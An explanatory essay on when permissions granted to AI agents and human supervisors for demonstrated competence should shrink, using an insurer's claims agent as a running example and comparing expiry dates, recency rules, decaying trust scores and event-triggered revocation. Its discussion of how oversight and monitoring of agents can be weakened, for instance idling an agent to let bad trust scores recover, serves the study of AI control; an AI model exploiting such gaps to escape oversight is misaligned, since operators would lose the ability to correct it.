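# When Permissions Granted for Competence Should Contract

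## Permissions tied to competence, and the ways competence can decay

A competence-based permission authorises a person or machine to do something after they have done a task well enough. Driving licences work this way, as do hospital rules about which operations a junior surgeon may perform alone. Researchers and companies now apply the same idea to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. An agent that does well in a test or trial period may then be allowed to spend more money, reach more systems or work with fewer checks. The permission usually outlasts the test, but competence can decay as people forget, vendors update software and the work changes. A scheme that covers only how to earn a permission leaves open when to reduce it.

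Competence is the ability to do a stated task to a stated standard under stated conditions, so an agent may be competent to handle claims for burst pipes but not for disputed injuries. A permission is what an AI system or a person may do without asking, including the scope of the work, any spending limit and the degree of supervision. Permissions can expand or contract, and contraction may mean a lower limit, more review or suspension. The operator is the person who runs or supervises an AI system, or who must take over from it. Decay is any fall in competence after it was first demonstrated, whatever the cause.

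### An insurer's claims agent

An insurer might use an AI agent to settle 100 claims a day. The agent can pay up to $5,000 on a claim without approval. Larger claims go to a claims officer, who also checks a sample of the smaller ones. She used to settle all the claims herself, and the insurer relies on her to take over again if the agent fails. When the insurer granted the permission, the agent made errors on 1% of claims, meaning that a careful expert would have decided them differently. That is an average of one error a day, or about 250 in a working year. If every claim reached the limit, the agent could pay out $500,000 a day without approval.

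The arrangement depends on the agent's competence at settling claims and the officer's competence at judging them. The insurer tested the agent but assumed the officer was competent because of her career.

American insurance law already ties some permissions to competence in a modest way. A section of the North Carolina General Statutes, *Claims handling for portable consumer electronic devices*, allows a preprogrammed computer system to produce the final resolution of claims on phones and similar devices if a licensed adjuster who is an officer of the business certifies the system as compliant. The Florida Statutes, in *Portable electronics insurance claims; exemption; licensure restriction* (2023), let employees without a licence enter data into such systems, with at most 25 of them under one licensed adjuster or agent. In both states the system and the junior staff rely on somebody else's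 licence, so that person's competence matters even when he or she settles no claims directly.

### From test to grant to use

A professional licence is a familiar human example of a permission tied to competence. A licensing body issues the licence to a candidate who passes an examination, and the holder may then do work that the law bars others from doing. Some licences require the holder to renew them by showing competence again, which the professions call recertification. A licence is coarse, since a person either holds it or does not.

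Medical training ties permission to competence more finely, through "entrustable professional activities". *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents* defines these as units of work that supervisors hand over once a trainee has shown the competence to do them unsupervised. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* sets out the usual five-step scale. The trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor directly involved, then with one on call, then with one who checks from a distance or afterwards, and finally supervises more junior colleagues.

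The best-known counterpart for AI agents appears in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), a paper from the University of Washington. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it sorts agents by the role left to that user. It calls the user at the lowest level an "operator", a narrower sense of the word than the one above.

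| Level | User's role | What the user does | A claims agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The officer settles each claim and asks the agent to summarise the policy |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | Officer and agent divide the day's claims, and she edits its drafts |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and feedback, but may have no direct means of taking over | The agent works through each claim and asks her how to read an unclear repair bill |
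| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent settles claims, and she approves payments above $5,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent settles everything |

The insurer's agent is therefore at level 4. The medical scale differs from this one at the top level, where a doctor becomes responsible for other people's work but an agent leaves the human with almost nothing to do.

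Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent can still have to ask before every action. To measure competence, they propose an "assisted evaluation", which finds the least human help an agent needs to meet a set standard. If an insurer requires 99% of claims to be settled correctly, the agent first works through a set of test claims alone, and if it reaches 99% it counts as level 5. If it reaches only 97%, the tester runs the set again and adds the approvals and rejections that a level 4 user would give. If the agent still falls short, the tester adds more help each round until it passes. The result applies to the agent and its human helper together, so a score of 99% with a skilled claims officer doesn't show how accurate the agent would be with one who is out of practice.

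The grant would be an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that caps the level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs private tests and either issues the certificate or sends the developer back to revise. Feng and colleagues attach no expiry date to the certificate, but a change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate it. The developer must then repeat the procedure, perhaps in a shortened form if the change is minor.

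The certificate and the evaluation are easy to confuse. A level 4 certificate is evidence that the claims agent will stop and ask at $5,000, but not that it gets the smaller claims right. An insurer would want both the certificate and the evaluation, but both are still sketches, and Feng and colleagues did not test them on a working agent. Current practice adds to the confusion. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

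Later proposals add rules for moving between levels. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent a separate tier for each skill, so the claims agent could work almost alone on cracked windscreens but only observe on house fires. Promotion requires evidence of competence on that skill and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion happens automatically when quality drops. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes "graduated authority", in which agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, such as the $5,000 limit, and agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention.

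Permissions often expand without a formal test. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, published by Digital Watch, reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions, including with its coding agent Claude Code. It describes experienced users who stop approving each step and let the agent run, though they also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. These users, too, grant permissions based on a track record, but they never write down what the record covered, which makes it harder to notice when it no longer applies.

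### What can go wrong after the grant

The simplest way competence can decay is that the actor gets worse. The claims agent may begin to misread repair invoices it used to read correctly after the vendor replaces its model or the insurer's engineers rewrite part of its harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, gives a model upgrade that worsens one of its metrics as an example of a trigger for demotion. The claims officer is more likely to get worse from lack of practice. After two years of approving the agent's payments, she may struggle to price a flooded kitchen from scratch. Tomašev and colleagues connect this worry to the "paradox of automation", which they credit to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge. The paradox is that when a machine takes over the routine cases, the person who must step in for the difficult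 ones loses the practice that the routine cases used to provide.

An actor can also become unfit for the work without getting any worse, because conditions have changed. If claimants start sending in AI-generated photographs of damage, the agent's error rate might rise from 1% to 3% even though it reads photographs as well as it did before. The same can happen to the officer. If the insurer raises the agent's volume from 100 claims a day to 400 and asks her to check the same share, she has a quarter of the time for each, and skill that was ample at the old pace may not be enough. Engineers use the word "drift" for a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the cases it handles. Drift doesn't always lower competence, and some of it is an improvement.

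In other cases, nobody knows of any change. The insurer last tested the agent eighteen months ago. The vendor may have adjusted the model since then without notice, and the agent may now err on 3% of claims, or on 0.5%. The old result is now stale evidence, meaning a past result that no longer describes the present system, person or conditions, whether or not competence has fallen. The evidence about the officer is weaker still, because it comes from work she did before the agent arrived. She may be as good as ever, but the insurer no longer has grounds for saying so. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and proposes that an agent keep its authority only while current evidence and current operating conditions justify it.

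The remedy depends on the cause. If the model has become worse, the old version should be restored, and if an officer is rusty, the officer needs practice. If conditions have changed, the permission should be narrowed so that the agent can keep the claims that resemble those in its test and hand over the rest. If the evidence is stale, a fresh test is needed, and any contraction in the meantime is a precaution that implies no fault in the agent or the officer.

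A decline in one competence can also hide a decline in the other. The insurer routinely judges the agent by its correction rate, the share of outputs that a human reviewer had to change. If the agent errs on 1% of the claims the officer reviews and she catches eight errors in ten, the correction rate is 0.8%. If the agent's error rate then doubles to 2% and she catches only four errors in ten, the correction rate is still 0.8%, but the errors she misses have risen sixfold, from 0.2% of reviewed claims to 1.2%.

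### Safety thresholds run the other way

The companies that build the most powerful models also attach rules to test results, but for a different purpose. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Similarly, in February 2026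 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

Under these policies a more capable model faces more restrictions, whereas the claims agent was given more freedom because it was accurate. The insurer is therefore harmed by a test that overstates its agent's ability, while a developer looking for dangerous capability has more reason to worry about a test that understates its model's. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. If Astra became worse at hacking, OpenAI would have a reason to relax its restrictions, while an insurer whose agent became worse at claims would have a reason to tighten the agent's. One model can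 fall under both kinds of rule, for instance when an insurer builds its agent on a model whose developer restricts cyber work.

### Four views, and the facts that divide them

One view is that permissions should lapse with time, either on a fixed expiry date or when the holder has not done the task within a stated recent period. *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa* takes this view of trainee doctors' permissions because health professionals may not go on performing the necessary skills. A rival view ties contraction to events, so the insurer should narrow the permission when the model, the harness, the mix of claims or the supervisor changes, much as a change invalidates an autonomy certificate. Others would base the limit on measured performance, lowering it when monitoring shows more errors and otherwise leaving it unchanged. A fourth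 view is that a good record should not widen high-stakes permissions in the first place, because the limit should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and who will answer for it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) leans towards this view, defining an agent's allowed autonomy by the accountability that an organisation is willing to assume.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Expiry dates suit the claims officer if unused skill fades roughly predictably and supervising the agent does not keep her in practice. They suit the agent only if its competence also tends to decline with time. Contracting permissions after a change depends on the insurer learning of the change, including any a vendor makes without notice. Performance-based limits require monitoring that can detect a rise in the error rate from 1% before many wrong payments are made, and a reviewer whose corrections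 remain a reliable standard. The case against rewarding a good record depends on how well a thousand correct small payments predict the handling of a rare large one. Renewing or contracting permissions also takes skilled people's time and delays the payment of honest claims, so it matters how much, if at all, such requirements improve results.

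## The view that permissions should lapse with time

The insurer set no end date on its agent's permission, so the agent can pay claims of up to $5,000 until somebody at the insurer notices a problem, trusts the evidence enough to act on it and accepts the extra work that a lower limit brings. If permissions lapse with time, the limit falls unless somebody shows that the agent is still competent, so the insurer has to make an effort to keep the permission rather than to end it.

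This matters most where a decline is hard to see. The insurer monitors the agent by its correction rate, which can stay at 0.8% while the errors that the claims officer misses rise sixfold. Permission holders are also poor judges of their own decline. *A Narrative Review of the Development and Outcomes of ABMS Member Board* (2024), from the American Board of Medical Specialties, cites studies in which doctors' assessments of their own expertise correlated only weakly with outside assessments. It also describes a "stability bias" that leads learners to underestimate how much they have forgotten. An officer whose skills have declined may therefore feel as sure of her judgement as ever, and a rule that relies on her to report the decline may not take effect for a long time.

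An expiry date also implies no wrongdoing, because it applies to good and bad holders alike. If a manager instead cuts the agent's limit on a suspicion, the vendor can dispute the evidence, and the manager may be wrong. Everyone knows the expiry date in advance, so the insurer can book the test before the permission runs out.

A permission can lapse a set time after the holder's last test or after the holder last did the task. The choice matters for the insurer's agent, which settled 100 claims yesterday but last sat a test eighteen months ago. The agent would keep its permission if the period ran from its last use, but would have lost it six months ago under a one-year limit that ran from its last test. The claims officer has never sat a test and has settled no claims herself for two years, so she would have lost her permission under either rule.

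### Clocks that run from the last test

American medical boards certify to the public that a doctor has shown the knowledge and skill a specialty requires. This certification is separate from the licence to practise medicine, and nearly a million physicians now hold it from the 24 boards. The first programme, in ophthalmology, dates from 1916, and for decades doctors who passed at the end of training stayed certified for life. The American Board of Family Medicine departed from this in 1968 by issuing certificates that expired. By 1995 every board had a plan for rechecking its specialists, and until 2000 the usual check was an examination every ten years.

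According to the American Board of Medical Specialties, the boards made the change for two reasons. Doctors' knowledge and clinical skills decline with time since their training, and medical science was growing so fast that some doctors were not keeping up. These reasons are independent, because a doctor who forgot nothing would still fall behind as the field changed, and the certificate would then be evidence of outdated competence. The review adds that a certifying body should set its renewal interval by how fast the knowledge and skills in its field change. The review comes from the boards' own umbrella organisation, and doctors dispute whether renewal improves their work.

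Doctors who kept lifetime certificates show what happens without an end date. In one survey the review describes, three quarters of paediatricians with such certificates thought the renewal programme was necessary for keeping up to date. Yet only 28% of the general paediatricians and 13% of the subspecialists were willing to take part in the general paediatrics programme. Half of the subspecialists would have joined one in their own subspecialty, so some of the reluctance was about relevance. Still, many of these doctors supported renewal but were unwilling to go through it themselves. If their certificates had lapsed automatically, they could not have kept them without renewing.

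An expiry date on a certificate has force only if a permission depends on the certificate being current. American hospitals decide which doctors may treat patients there, and many ask for board certification. In a survey about surgeons and other specialists, 82% of the hospitals let doctors keep these privileges after their certificates had expired, as did two thirds of the hospitals that required doctors to take part in the renewal programme. An insurer could make the same mistake by giving its agent's test result an expiry date but leaving the $5,000 limit in the payment software unchanged when the result expires.

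The boards have since moved away from the ten-year examination. The American Board of Anesthesiology began a pilot of online testing in 2014, and over the next seven years every board adopted some alternative to the single sitting. New standards for this continuing assessment took effect in 2024. The newer formats take less of doctors' time, require no days away from practice and give feedback as they go. Because the tests are less of a burden, boards can give them more often, which matters a good deal for how long a permission should run.

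Under the European Union's AI Act, certificates for AI systems expire. "Notified bodies", organisations that a government has designated to check whether systems meet the Act's requirements, issue them. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate is valid for the period it states, up to five years for AI systems covered by the product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I and up to four for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The provider can ask for an extension of up to the same length, but only after a re-assessment. If the notified body finds before the expiry date that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

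In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. It left Article 44 unchanged, and that article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it postponed the requirements that a system must meet to get a certificate, which include standards for accuracy and robustness. These will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Even then, few systems will need a certificate. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, are the only Annex III systems that currently require a notified body, so the insurer's claims agent would not need a certificate.

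Under Article 44, a certificate can last up to four years, which is a long time for an AI system. A notified body can set a shorter period, but nothing in the article ties its length to how fast the system or its surroundings change. For most of a certificate's life, its accuracy would depend on the notified body finding out about problems, and an expiry date is supposed to remove that dependence.

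### Clocks that run from the last use

Under a recency rule, a permission lasts only while its holder keeps doing the task. In a well-known American example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* requires pilots to have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the preceding 90 days before they command an aircraft carrying passengers. The pilot must have been the only person working the controls, in an aircraft of the same category and class. To carry passengers at night, the pilot must also have made the landings at night and to a full stop. Take-offs and landings in approved simulators count. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* sets a similar 90-day rule for airline pilots, who must make their take-offs and landings in the type of aeroplane they will fly.

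Only a narrow permission lapses, and it is quick to regain. A private pilot who has not flown for months keeps the licence but cannot carry passengers. The pilot can restore that permission by flying three circuits of the airfield alone in daylight, without an examiner watching.

The rule becomes stricter as the flying becomes harder. To fly in cloud by instruments, a pilot must have logged six instrument approaches and some holding and tracking exercises within the past six months. A pilot who falls behind can catch up by practising, but after more than six further months must pass a proficiency check with an instructor, examiner or other authorised tester. The time limit for flying with night-vision goggles is shorter when passengers are also at risk. The pilot must have practised within the past two months to carry passengers, or within the past four to fly without them, and after that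 needs fresh practice or a check.

Experience can extend the time before a permission lapses. Some pilots of large turbine aeroplanes who have logged at least 1,500 hours may spread their three required night landings over six months instead of 90 days, provided they have also flown the same type for 15 hours in the past 90 days. This exception seems to be based on the assumption that a practised skill fades more slowly, which research on forgetting can test.

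Nuclear reactor operators must meet requirements for both periodic checks and recent work. *Part 55* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to pass a written examination and an operating test before they get a licence, and to have a medical examination every two years. To remain active, a power-reactor operator must also serve at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. This is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a tenth of a full-time job.

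An operator who falls short keeps the licence but may not resume licensed duties until the plant certifies that the operator's qualifications are current and that he or she has worked at least 40 hours of shifts under the direction of a licensed colleague. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. Even operators who never miss a shift go through requalification programmes of up to two years each, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination once per programme. An operator may work a full year of shifts without facing an emergency, and regulators evidently do not regard time at the controls as enough on its own.

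The pilot's 90 days roll forward from each flight, but the reactor operator's quarters are fixed. An operator could therefore work seven shifts in the first week of January and the next seven in the last week of June, and stay active through a gap of more than five months. A recency rule for the claims officer should use a rolling window if the aim is to limit how long she goes without practice.

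Such a rule might require her to settle 20 claims herself every 90 days, without seeing the agent's answers. Approving 2,000 of the agent's payments would not count, just as a pilot gets no credit for landings that somebody else flew. Part 55 similarly defines active performance as holding a shift position that requires a licence and carrying out its duties. Whether supervising an agent maintains a person's own skill is an empirical question, but these rules don't rely on it doing so.

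Recency rules count performances without grading them. A pilot who makes three rough landings has still met the 90-day requirement. Because any use resets the clock, a busy AI agent could settle 100 claims a day for years, get steadily worse and never lose its permission. The rules have more effect on tasks that come up rarely. If the agent has permission to settle house-fire claims and none has come in since last winter, its record on them is old even though it settled a burst-pipe claim an hour ago.

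### Trust scores with a half-life

Both kinds of clock end permission abruptly. A pilot who is current on day 90 is no longer current on day 91, though little has changed overnight. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a gradual version for AI agents. Each agent has five scores between 0 and 1, which start at a baseline that is normally 0.5. They measure whether the agent's stated confidence matches what happens, whether it asks humans for help at the right moments, whether it finishes what it starts, how rarely it has to reverse its own actions, and whether it adapts when the controlling software refuses a request. The scores come from a signed log that the agent cannot edit.

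When new evidence stops coming in, each score drifts back towards the baseline. Each score has a half-life, the time in which its gap from the baseline must shrink by at least half. Sato's default half-life is 30 days for finishing tasks and avoiding reversals, 45 days for asking for help and adapting, and 60 days for the match between confidence and outcome, which he regards as a stable property of an agent's design. He reports no measurements to support these defaults, and whoever runs the agents can change them.

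Sato states conditions rather than an equation, but the usual formula for a half-life satisfies them:

S(t) = B + (S₀ − B) · 2^(−t/H)

Here S₀ is the score when the last evidence came in, t is the number of days since then, B is the baseline and H is the half-life in days. With B = 0.5 and H = 30, an agent that stops work with a score of 0.9 starts 0.4 above the baseline. That gap halves every 30 days, so the score is 0.7 after 30 days and 0.6 after 60, and it never quite reaches 0.5. In Sato's own worked example, which he labels illustrative, a task-completion score falls from 0.87 to 0.685 over 45 days, but the formula gives 0.63.

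A falling score does not by itself lower the agent's "mandate ceiling", the overall level of authority a human has granted it. If a score crosses a threshold, the software recommends reducing the ceiling, and a human normally has to approve the reduction, though the organisation can let the least urgent reductions take effect automatically. Increases always need a human's approval. In the worked example, an agent sits idle for 45 days and all five of its scores fall, but it keeps the highest ceiling because no score has crossed a threshold. Idleness can never push a score below the baseline, so it could never trigger a threshold of 0.5 or less on its own.

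Decay can still narrow what an agent may do, because Sato lets access rules check the scores at each request. One of his sample rules requires a task-completion score of at least 0.75 before an agent may make certain changes to network traffic. Under the formula, an agent that became idle with a score of 0.9 would drop below 0.75 after about 20 days, and the software would then refuse the request without anyone having reviewed the case. Organisations can use such rules to make permissions lapse automatically, but those that don't want this should take care over which rules check the scores.

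The proposal has two conflicting conditions for low scores. Under the first, no score may rise without new evidence. Under the second, a score below the baseline of 0.5 rises towards it over time, so an agent that left off at 0.2 would reach 0.35 after 30 days and about 0.43 after 60 without any new good work. That rise makes some sense if 0.5 means "we don't know", since old bad evidence goes stale just as old good evidence does. But it would let the owner of a failing agent stop using it for two months and bring it back with most of its bad record gone. For permissions, it is safer to keep the first condition and drop the second, so that only scores above the baseline fall with time.

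A more basic doubt is whether the scores measure competence. An agent gets credit for finishing a task when it reaches its declared goal, and for good self-assessment when it is confident in an action and the controlling software permits it. A claims agent that confidently paid the wrong amount, within its limit, could get credit for both. Activity also stops the decay over time, so the decay would hardly affect a busy agent.

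The proposal comes from one company, MyAuberge K.K. in Nagano, Japan, where its only author, Sato, works. He published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Such drafts are not standards, and they expire after at most six months. Sato posted the first version on 24 May 2026, with an expiry date of 24 November. On 5 September he posted a revised version with the same decay rules. This version is valid until 5 March 2027.

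### How often to test

Ninety days, four years and ten years are all round numbers, which raises the question of how to choose a sensible interval. Engineers who schedule inspections treat that choice as a trade-off. Frequent tests cost money, but infrequent ones let a decline go unnoticed for longer.

Suppose a test costs c and the insurer runs one every T days. Testing then costs c/T a day. Suppose also that declines arrive at a rate of λ per day, and that an undetected decline costs d for each day it lasts. The chance of a decline between two tests is about λT. On average it begins halfway through the interval and goes unnoticed for T/2 days, at a cost of dT/2. The expected loss per interval is therefore λT × dT/2, and dividing by T days gives λdT/2 a day. The total to minimise is

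c/T + λdT/2

The first term shrinks as T grows and the second grows with it. Setting the derivative to zero gives c/T² = λd/2, and so

T = √(2c/(λd))

For the claims agent, a test of 500 past claims costs $2,000, mostly for experts to establish the right answers. Declines happen once a year on average, so λ is 1/365. A typical decline raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, which means two extra errors a day on 100 daily claims. At $250 per error, d is $500 a day. The formula gives √2,920, or about 54 days between tests. At that interval, testing costs about $37 a day and undetected declines cost another $37. This assumes the agent works every day of the year. If it works only 250 days, the interval is 45 working days, or nine weeks.

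The approximation holds when λT is small, meaning a decline between consecutive tests is unlikely. Here λT is 0.15, which is small enough. Over longer intervals the formula overstates the loss because it counts new declines in an agent that has already declined. If a second decline does no further harm, the exact average loss is d[1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)] a day, and the best interval is 57 days instead of 54. The table uses the exact formula.

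| Days between tests | Cost of testing per day | Loss from undetected declines per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $286 | $5 | $290 |
| 30 | $67 | $20 | $87 |
| 54 | $37 | $35 | $72 |
| 90 | $22 | $57 | $79 |
| 365 | $5 | $184 | $189 |
| 1,460 (four years) | $1 | $377 | $379 |

The cost curve is fairly flat near its minimum, and any interval from one month to three costs at most a fifth more than the best one. The insurer has no good way of measuring λ, but it doesn't need a precise value. Because of the square root, a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two. Testing weekly or every four years would still be an expensive mistake. With these figures for harm and frequency, a four-year interval would be the cheapest choice only if each test cost about $166,000. If a test cost more than $182,500, which is what an average year of undetected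 decline costs, it would be cheaper never to test.

Under the formula, wider permissions should also lapse sooner. If the insurer raised the agent's limit so that an undetected decline cost $5,000 a day instead of $500, the best interval would drop to 17 days. The rule for night-vision goggles similarly sets a shorter period when a mistake could harm passengers.

The formula makes a fixed schedule look better than it is because it assumes that the test always catches a decline, that the insurer repairs the fault at once, and that nothing else would have revealed it earlier. It also treats every decline as sudden, though some are gradual. Even at the best interval, a decline goes unnoticed for 27 days on average and costs $13,500 before the test finds it. An insurer that could spot trouble within a week from its daily figures would need a fixed schedule much less.

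### Why software might need an expiry date

The obvious objection is that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change in storage. Pilots and surgeons forget, so a time limit makes sense for them, but a claims agent that has been switched off for six months has forgotten nothing. On this view, a 30-day half-life for an idle agent's permissions wrongly assumes that the agent forgets as people do.

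The objection is correct about forgetting, and it counts against recency rules for AI agents in particular, because doing the task again does not refresh a fixed model. But forgetting was only one of the medical boards' two reasons, and the other applies equally to software. Repair costs rise and policy wordings change while the agent's weights stay the same, so the insurer's old test result can become outdated. Sato claims only that an agent's trustworthiness after a long absence is uncertain, not that it has fallen.

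The insurer should test the agent after every change it knows about, but it would still need scheduled tests to catch other declines. If testing after known changes caught nine declines in every ten, undetected declines would come once in ten years instead of once a year. The formula would then lengthen the interval between scheduled tests from 54 days to 171, or about two tests a year.

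## The view that permissions should contract when something changes

A claims agent gets worse, or becomes unfit for the work, because its model, its prompt or the claims have changed, not because 54 days have passed. People who want permissions to depend on events therefore regard time as a poor stand-in for these causes. They would have a change trigger a review, and would narrow the permission until somebody completes the review.

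A fixed expiry date can be too late or too early. If the vendor replaces the model on the second day of a 54-day permission, the agent works for another 52 days on the basis of a test that a different model passed. If nothing changes for a year, the insurer pays for six tests and learns nothing new.

An event also helps the insurer decide which permissions to check. New policy wording on flood damage casts doubt on the agent's handling of flood claims but not of cracked windscreens, so the insurer can test 50 flood claims and leave the other permissions alone. The passing of time casts the same vague doubt on every permission. Tomašev and colleagues list continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring as the options for delegated work. They also say that rigid checking procedures suit stable conditions, while uncertain conditions need oversight that adapts.

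### Valid evidence and applicable evidence

Mehdi Shajari, an independent researcher in Canada, worked out a detailed version of this view for AI agents in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. Under this scheme, a test result can support a permission only if it is both valid and applicable. A result is valid if it is genuine and has not expired, and it is applicable if the conditions assumed in the test still hold.

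Suppose the insurer tested its agent on 500 past claims, using one particular model and photographs that claimants had really taken. If the vendor then replaces the model, the result is still valid as a record of what the old model did, but it is no longer applicable because the insurer now uses a different system. The insurer can recognise this form of stale evidence without deciding whether the new model is worse.

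The software first discards evidence that fails either condition. It then works out which "assurance claims" the rest supports, meaning general conclusions such as "this agent reads damage photographs reliably". The organisation's policy turns those conclusions into a permission. Finally, the permission must stay within a ceiling that a human has set. In symbols, if X is the present state of the agent and its surroundings,

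E* = {evidence that is valid now and applicable to X}

A = F(ceiling, X, E*, C, P), where A is never wider than the ceiling

Here C stands for the supported conclusions, P for the policy and A for the resulting permission. New evidence can restore or expand a permission below the ceiling, but only a human can raise the ceiling, so an agent gains no authority by learning a new skill.

A change can make a permission wider in one respect and narrower in another, because a permission has several parts, including the kinds of action it allows, its value limit and the approvals it requires. For example, the insurer might cut the agent's limit from $5,000 to $3,000 but let it handle a new type of claim. Shajari treats such changes as neither contractions nor expansions.

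Applied to the claims agent, the scheme might work as follows.

| What happens | Is the old test valid? | Is it applicable? | What the insurer's policy might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Yes | No | Send every payment to the officer until a new test |
| Claimants send AI-generated photographs | Yes | Not to claims that rely on photographs | Send those claims to the officer |
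| The insurer finds errors in the test's answer key | No | Irrelevant | Correct the key and mark the test again |
| An engineer changes the colours of the dashboard | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

An agent that rewrites its own memory or instructions as it works is a harder case, because its harness may change every day. Shajari offers three responses. The organisation can confine the changed agent to practice work or approved actions until it passes a new test, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the original test was broad enough to cover that kind of change.

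### Work approved before the change

Narrowing a permission is of little use if work approved under the old one is still waiting to go out. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose permission has a version number, called an "epoch". An order is approved under epoch 41 and joins a queue. Before a program sends the order to the broker, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. If the program treats every queued order as approved, it will place an order the agent no longer has permission to place.

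To prevent this, each approval carries its epoch number, and a checkpoint just before the broker compares that number with the current one. The approval's number is 41 and the current one is 42, so the checkpoint refuses the order. The agent may apply again, but the order must then pass every check under epoch 42. Nobody edited a policy in this example, so a system that cancelled approvals only when someone changed a rule would have let the order through.

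The claims agent could run into the same trouble. Suppose it approves a batch of payments on Friday that the bank will receive on Monday. On Saturday the insurer discovers that a group of claimants has been submitting AI-generated photographs, and it withdraws the agent's permission to settle claims that rely on them. Some of Friday's payments rely on such photographs, so those payments need another review.

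However, using a single number makes the checkpoint refuse too many payments. It would also refuse the payments in Friday's batch that are based on plumbers' invoices, because any change to the permission moves the whole agent to a new epoch. If the insurer had replaced the model on Saturday, the checkpoint would even refuse payments that the old, tested model had decided properly. Shajari suggests adding separate numbers for separate tasks later, but has not built them.

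The opposite problem arises when one approval becomes invalid but the general permission stays the same. For example, an agent allowed to place orders of up to $10,000 might have an $8,000 order queued when the compliance department withdraws clearance for it. The epoch does not change in such cases, so the scheme provides a second, optional version number for them, which the prototype does not include.

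A check made when the agent first asks for approval can be out of date by the time the money moves, and even a check made just before payment leaves a small gap. To close the gap completely, the bank's or broker's own system must compare the numbers as it accepts the transaction. Once an outside bank has irrevocably accepted a payment, contracting the agent's permissions cannot stop it.

### The trading prototype

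Shajari tested the scheme by adding it to AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading program, and connecting it to a simulated broker. Each scenario changed one thing and held the rest fixed.

In the most informative scenario, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, under a human-set ceiling of $30,000. Shajari then switched the market from a normal state to an unfamiliar one without changing the agent's model, prompt or tools. The earlier test evidence was still valid, but it didn't apply to the new market state. The agent's order limit fell to $1,000, and it lost its permission to trade live and could only propose practice orders for a human to approve. The agent got its original permission back when the market returned to normal.

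Another scenario tested two policies on the same facts. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one set the limit at $5,000 and let live trading continue. Evidence alone therefore does not determine how far a permission should contract, because somebody has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Replacing the model also narrowed the agent's permission, though the paper does not report by how much. Changing the dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended.

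To test the stale approval, Shajari had an order approved under epoch 1, moved the system to epoch 2 and then presented the order directly to the checkpoint, without a queue. The checkpoint refused it, and the broker received nothing.

All 48 automated tests of the trading version passed, which is good evidence that the software follows its rules but weak evidence that the rules would protect anyone. Shajari designed the scheme, wrote the software and chose the scenarios, and has two patent applications pending in the area. The experiments fed each change directly to the software, so they did not measure whether a working system would notice it. They also did not compare the scheme with a simpler one, such as short-lived approvals combined with a handwritten list of the changes that affect each permission. Shajari acknowledges both gaps and claims no results outside trading.

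### Substantial modification in European law

The EU's AI Act already contains an event-based rule. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment must undergo a new one after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation continues to use it. *Recital 128* says the modified system should be treated as a new system, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a modification.

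CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out the two parts of the Act's definition. The change must be one the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and it must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research organisation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

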